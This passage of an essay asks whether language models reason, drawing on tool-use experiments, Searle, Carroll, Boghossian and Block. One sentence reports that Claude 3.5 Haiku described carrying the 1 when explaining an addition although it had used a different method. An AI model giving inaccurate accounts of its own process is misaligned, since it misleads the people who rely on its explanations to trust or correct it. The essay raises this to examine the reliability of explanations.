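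Shojaee and colleagues partly agree. They say that tools become valuable when the code for solving a problem is unknown and the model has to develop it. They also ask how a model that can't carry out steps reliably could write complex code. This doubt is reasonable, but it proved wrong for the Tower of Hanoi, where models that failed with nine disks when they traced their own programs succeeded when Python ran them. Few programmers could make 32,767 moves without a mistake either. Still, a test without tools is the right way to find out whether a model can keep track of a long argument that no program can carry out for it.

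### The man in the room

The Apple team also appeals to the Chinese room, a thought experiment from Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits alone with a rule book in English that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to the ones he receives. His replies are so good that people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but he is only matching shapes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes a narrow conclusion from a broad one. The narrow one is that programming a computer may make it seem to understand language but can't make it really understand. The broad one is that human minds are products of biology that a computer can at best simulate, not information-processing systems like computers.

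Shojaee and colleagues take Searle's Chinese room to show that one can use tools effectively without comprehension. But the man in the room carries out a long procedure by hand without mistakes, as they wanted their models to do with the pseudocode, and he does it without understanding it. When a model writes a program, Python carries out the procedure, and the model's role is closer to that of whoever wrote the rule book, who presumably knew Chinese. If Searle is right, the model still doesn't understand, because computing the next token is also running a program. His argument would then apply to every language model, with or without tools, so it gives no reason to prefer a test that forbids them.

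The best-known answer is the systems reply, which says that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rules and notes does. Searle responded by having the man memorize the rules and do everything in his head, so that he is the whole system and still knows no Chinese. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, answered this version in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990). He argued that the man would be running an interpreter, as computers do all the time. When an interpreter runs a chess program, we don't ask whether the interpreter knows chess. Similarly, the man could truthfully report that he knows no Chinese even if the process he carries out amounts to understanding it.

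McCarthy's reply shows that we can't infer what the system lacks from what the man lacks, but it doesn't show that the system understands anything. Searle can still ask what connects the system's symbols to the world. That question matters a great deal to whether a model understands what a block is, but less to whether the steps of an argument follow from one another. A person can derive q from "p or q" and "not p" without knowing what either letter stands for.

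### The model and its interpreter as one system

Perhaps the model and its interpreter reason together. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defend a general version of this idea in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They argue that a process outside a person's head is part of the person's thinking if we would readily call it that were it inside the head. A person and an object that influence each other can form a "coupled system", which becomes less capable if we take the object away. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this claim about processing from a more contentious claim about beliefs, which concerns Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook as his memory. Only the claim about processing, which covers a calculator that someone always carries and consistently uses, matters for an interpreter.

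A person who worked through the Tower of Hanoi in their head would be thinking, so by this standard Python's moves are part of the combined system's thinking. The case is stronger for tool-integrated reasoning than for PAL, because in PAL the result never goes back to the model. The requirement that removing the object should make a difference also excludes some tools. DeepEyes answered questions about pictures just as well when its zoom tool returned random parts of the image, so the tool contributed little. Even the Apple experiments allowed one external aid, since the models could write up to 64,000 tokens and read them back, as a person uses scratch paper.

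But a part of a system can make an inference that the whole does not. In an example from Gottlieb and colleagues, the early visual system has to infer distant objects from ambiguous signals, but nobody thinks that a person who sees a chair has inferred it. Similarly, Z3 can deduce that Bo arrives last without the model, or the model and Z3 together, having deduced it. If a manager forwarded a tax question to an accountant and read out the reply, we would say that the accountant, not the manager, had worked out the bill. The accountant supplied the method, as Z3 does when it receives only constraints. When the model writes Python, the model supplies the method. So credit for the reasoning should depend on how the system divides the work.

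Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that a language model with reasoning tools is sufficient for true intelligence. His paper, "Tools Are All You Need", appears in the workshop proceedings *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, edited by Nerode and Liu (2024). Kautz divides thinking into a quick, effortless kind, which language models already do well, and a slow, deliberate kind, which they can leave to tools. In his view, building a theorem prover inside a neural network would be "computationally perverse" after 70 years of work on provers. People also reason better with notations and methods that others invented.

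As evidence, Kautz describes a few conversations with GPT-4. In one puzzle, Alice, Bob and Charles live in three houses in a row, and the dog's house is not next to the cat's. GPT-4 wrote out the correct arrangement and a wrong one, then chose the wrong one, in which the dog lived next door to the cat. With a solver, it got the puzzle right. In another puzzle, Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. We aren't told whether Anne is married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. GPT-4 used the solver to check only whether the conclusion *could* be true. It added the opposite of the conclusion, as we did for the arrival puzzle, only after Kautz had explained the method.

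In that example, an important part of the reasoning came from the person who wrote the prompt. The conversations show that a model can use a solver well after some teaching, but they are too few to support a theory of intelligence. Kautz also counts consciousness as an ingredient of intelligence, but the only sign of it Kautz offers is the models' ability to comment on their own steps. Since then, models without tools have written proofs at Olympiad gold-medal level, so deliberate thinking doesn't always need a solver. Kautz's argument for using a solver on problems that suit it is still good.

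### Why a rule can't be one more premise

Whichever system we credit with the reasoning, something in it has to get from premises to a conclusion. Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, showed in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) that adding premises is not enough. The Tortoise accepts two statements:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
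- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

But the Tortoise doesn't accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has Achilles write this down, but still doesn't accept Z. It then wants Achilles to add (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise still doesn't accept Z.

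A reasoner must at some point apply a rule instead of adding it to its accepted premises. A solver does this because its rules are built into the way it runs. Without some procedure for using "if" statements, a solver would gain nothing from receiving C, D and a thousand more premises. This helps explain why giving models the pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi didn't improve their scores, a result that surprised the Apple team. The models could already state the procedure, and more text, like the premises Achilles adds to his notebook, could not guarantee that they would follow it. They made many correct moves before going wrong, so they could apply the procedure, but not reliably enough.

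### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) says that to infer, a person must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. He calls this the Taking Condition. Suppose a depressed man often thinks "I am having so much fun", and each time this makes him think "Yet there is so much suffering in the world." The first thought causes the second, but he hasn't inferred anything, because he doesn't take the first to support the second. The condition's appeal is that it makes reasoning something a person does, rather than something that happens to them. It also explains why a mathematician, unlike a scientist, minds hearing that the premises only make a conclusion likely. The mathematician took the premises to guarantee it.

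It is much harder to say what taking is. If it is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, it can't be another premise, or Carroll's regress begins again. Such a belief also seems too sophisticated for a child who sees a friend's bicycle by a tree and infers that the friend is hiding somewhere else. Perhaps it's enough that people would give the premises as their reasons if asked. Boghossian objects that their answer may be good evidence of their reasons, but it can't make the premises their reasons. A language model's explanation isn't always even good evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the 1, but the model had used a different method.

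Explaining taking as following a rule also leads to a regress, though it looks like a better account. Suppose my rule is to answer every email at once. To follow it, I have to notice that an email has arrived and conclude that I should answer it, which is already an inference. If we say instead that the right thoughts follow one another automatically, we can no longer distinguish inference from the depressed man's train of thought. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, report that Boghossian ends up treating inference as primitive, something we can't analyze into simpler parts. That would leave no clear way to test whether a language model, or another person, makes inferences.

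McHugh and Way think we should drop the condition. They argue that it is too demanding for children and animals, and that nobody has explained how taking leads anyone to a conclusion. We also don't need the condition to explain the case of the depressed man, because we can say that he isn't following a rule or trying to find out what is true. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge we ordinarily gain by inference. Wright (2012) points out that people also infer from suppositions they don't believe, as when we supposed that Bo was not last in order to show that he must be. In a later paper, Boghossian says that quick, effortless inferences, such as from rain last night to wet streets this morning, don't seem to involve a state of taking at all.

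McHugh and Way accept the weaker claim that a person who infers treats the premises as supporting the conclusion, and is irrational if they also judge that the premises don't support it. Hlobil (2014), in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference*, compares this combination with Moore's paradox, the oddness of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it is." It is just as odd to say "My horoscope is good, so I will pass the test, but horoscopes are no evidence about tests."

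We can look for this kind of inconsistency in what a model writes. Arkoudas and Batzoglou came close to finding it when they found that models use steps in proofs that the same models reject as invalid when asked about them separately. It would be more damaging if a model rejected a step and relied on it in the same proof.

Gottlieb and colleagues try to settle the matter by asking what can change a model's transitions from one thought to another. Reasons can change an inference, while an association changes only through conditioning. They compare further pretraining to ringing a bell without bringing food until a dog stops salivating, and training on human ratings to giving the dog a shock whenever it leaves the yard. Changing a setting such as temperature doesn't act on any particular transition. They argue that talking to the model doesn't give it reasons either, though it certainly looks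 that way, because its weights stay fixed during a conversation. It therefore can't acquire a belief, and without a belief it can't act on a reason.

This last step is weak. A person with severe amnesia can't store what we tell them, but can still reason from it while we are talking. Gottlieb and colleagues count momentary judgments as thoughts, along with lasting beliefs. They also admit that a model doesn't seem to be merely associating when it is given 1 paired with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and then pairs 4 with 9. Their argument is more convincing about what a model permanently believes than about how it works through the problem in its prompt.

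### What right and wrong answers can prove

The philosopher Ned Block argued that no amount of correct behavior is enough to prove intelligence, because it also matters how a machine produces the behavior. If he is right, we can't avoid these difficulties by judging a model only by its answers. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), he imagined a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour because its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length. Whatever a person types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. Block argued that the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster and that its good replies show only the intelligence of its programmers.

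The machine would be too large to build, and that is useful evidence about real models. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of twenty-digit numbers. A network with a trillion (10¹²) weights can't store a sum for every pair, so if it reliably adds any two such numbers, it must be calculating. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues similarly, but more broadly, that once we see that language models are not just repeating their training data, it takes little more to conclude that they infer. The paper counts a system as a general reasoner if it regularly makes reasonably good inferences in many areas, such as causation and logic, without relying on pure memorization or something close to it.

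A model that doesn't look up stored answers could still be doing many things short of logical reasoning. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes a model that reads "smoke" and writes "fire" because the words often occur together in its training data as effect and cause. The result looks like an inference to the best explanation, but it requires no understanding of how fires produce smoke. Kambhampati's approximate retrieval also falls between looking up an answer and proving it. To tell these possibilities apart, we need problems on which they lead to different answers, or evidence from inside the network.

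Wrong answers are not conclusive either. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a person knows, from performance, what they do with it. Someone who adds badly when tired still knows how to add. Gottlieb and colleagues describe a theory of inference in which a rule can be built into a mind that rarely follows it, because other things keep interfering. The same may be true of the model that chose the right checker to move but left a checker out when copying the row.

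This defense could excuse any failure unless someone names what interferes and shows that the model succeeds without it. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models did succeed once Python kept track of the disks. But models also failed on the problem about Alice's brother, where there was almost nothing to keep track of, so those failures are better evidence that the models lacked the ability, or had it only for familiar questions. We should apply the same standard to people, who also make errors of this kind.

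### A caution about the word

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics". He argued that a programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what they need to prove. Quanta Magazine quotes his suggestion to call the loop G0034 instead and see whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

The names "reasoning model" and "chain of thought" make it tempting to read a model's intermediate text as a record of thinking. Calling them "a model trained on rewards for correct answers" and "the text before an answer" would make that reading less tempting without changing any of the experimental results. Unflattering names can also mislead. Kambhampati's word "mumblings" suggests that the intermediate text has no meaningful role, which also needs evidence.

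Højer argues that the term "reasoning", applied to language models, adds nothing to the notion of inference under uncertainty, and recommends studying properties we can measure. That would clarify many disputes. But "inference" is no clearer a term, since engineers use it for any run of a trained model and philosophers disagree about what a person must do to infer something.

### When a result deserves trust

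Whether a model reasons does not by itself determine what we can trust it to do. A person can reason and be wrong, and we can have good grounds for accepting a result without knowing whether reasoning produced it. Quanta Magazine draws a closer connection in its introduction to an interview with Melanie Mitchell, stating that the difference between reasoning and only appearing to reason determines what we can trust a model to do.

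One reason to trust a model is a good record. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, relies on complex statistical associations that nobody understands but that seem to work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks discussing what models can do is more productive than arguing about how they do it. If a model gets 300 randomly chosen problems right in a row, we can be about 95% confident that it fails on less than 1% of problems of that sort, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing so well (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). We can infer little from this about other sorts of problems, since a model with an excellent record on famous riddles can fail when someone removes the trick.

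Boghossian gives an example that seems to show that reliability alone does not justify an inference. Suppose someone claims to infer Fermat's Last Theorem from the basic axioms of arithmetic, with no steps in between and without knowing the proof. This inference can never lead from truth to falsehood, but the person has no justification for making it. A defender of reliability could answer that we should judge the habit of mind behind the inference rather than the single inference. If someone made hundreds of such inferences and was always right, we would begin to believe them, though mathematicians would still ask for a proof.

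When software can check a proof, we need to trust only the checker and the formal statement, whatever the author's track record. Boghossian, in a symposium with Timothy Williamson, gives two necessary but not sufficient conditions for an inference to justify its conclusion. The person must be justified in believing the premises, and that justification must not depend on already being justified in believing the conclusion. People who use solvers can easily break the second condition. If someone accepts a model's formulas for the arrival puzzle only because Z3 then gives the answer they expected, they have no more reason to believe that answer than they had before running Z3.

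An explanation that a person can follow shows why an answer is right, which neither a record nor a solver's verdict does. Z3's `unsat` establishes that Bo is last. The argument by elimination, which rules out Cal and Ann, also shows that this conclusion depends on there being only three people. If Dee joined them, Bo might no longer be last. The explanation doesn't have to describe how the model found the answer, because we can check the argument ourselves.

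Many questions have no proof to check, and Mitchell wants models to give "the right answer for the right reason" on those questions too. Suppose a model explains a diagnosis by listing symptoms. A doctor can judge whether the symptoms support the diagnosis. But if the model based the diagnosis on another doctor's opinion in the notes, its explanation won't help anyone predict what the model will say about the next patient with the same symptoms.
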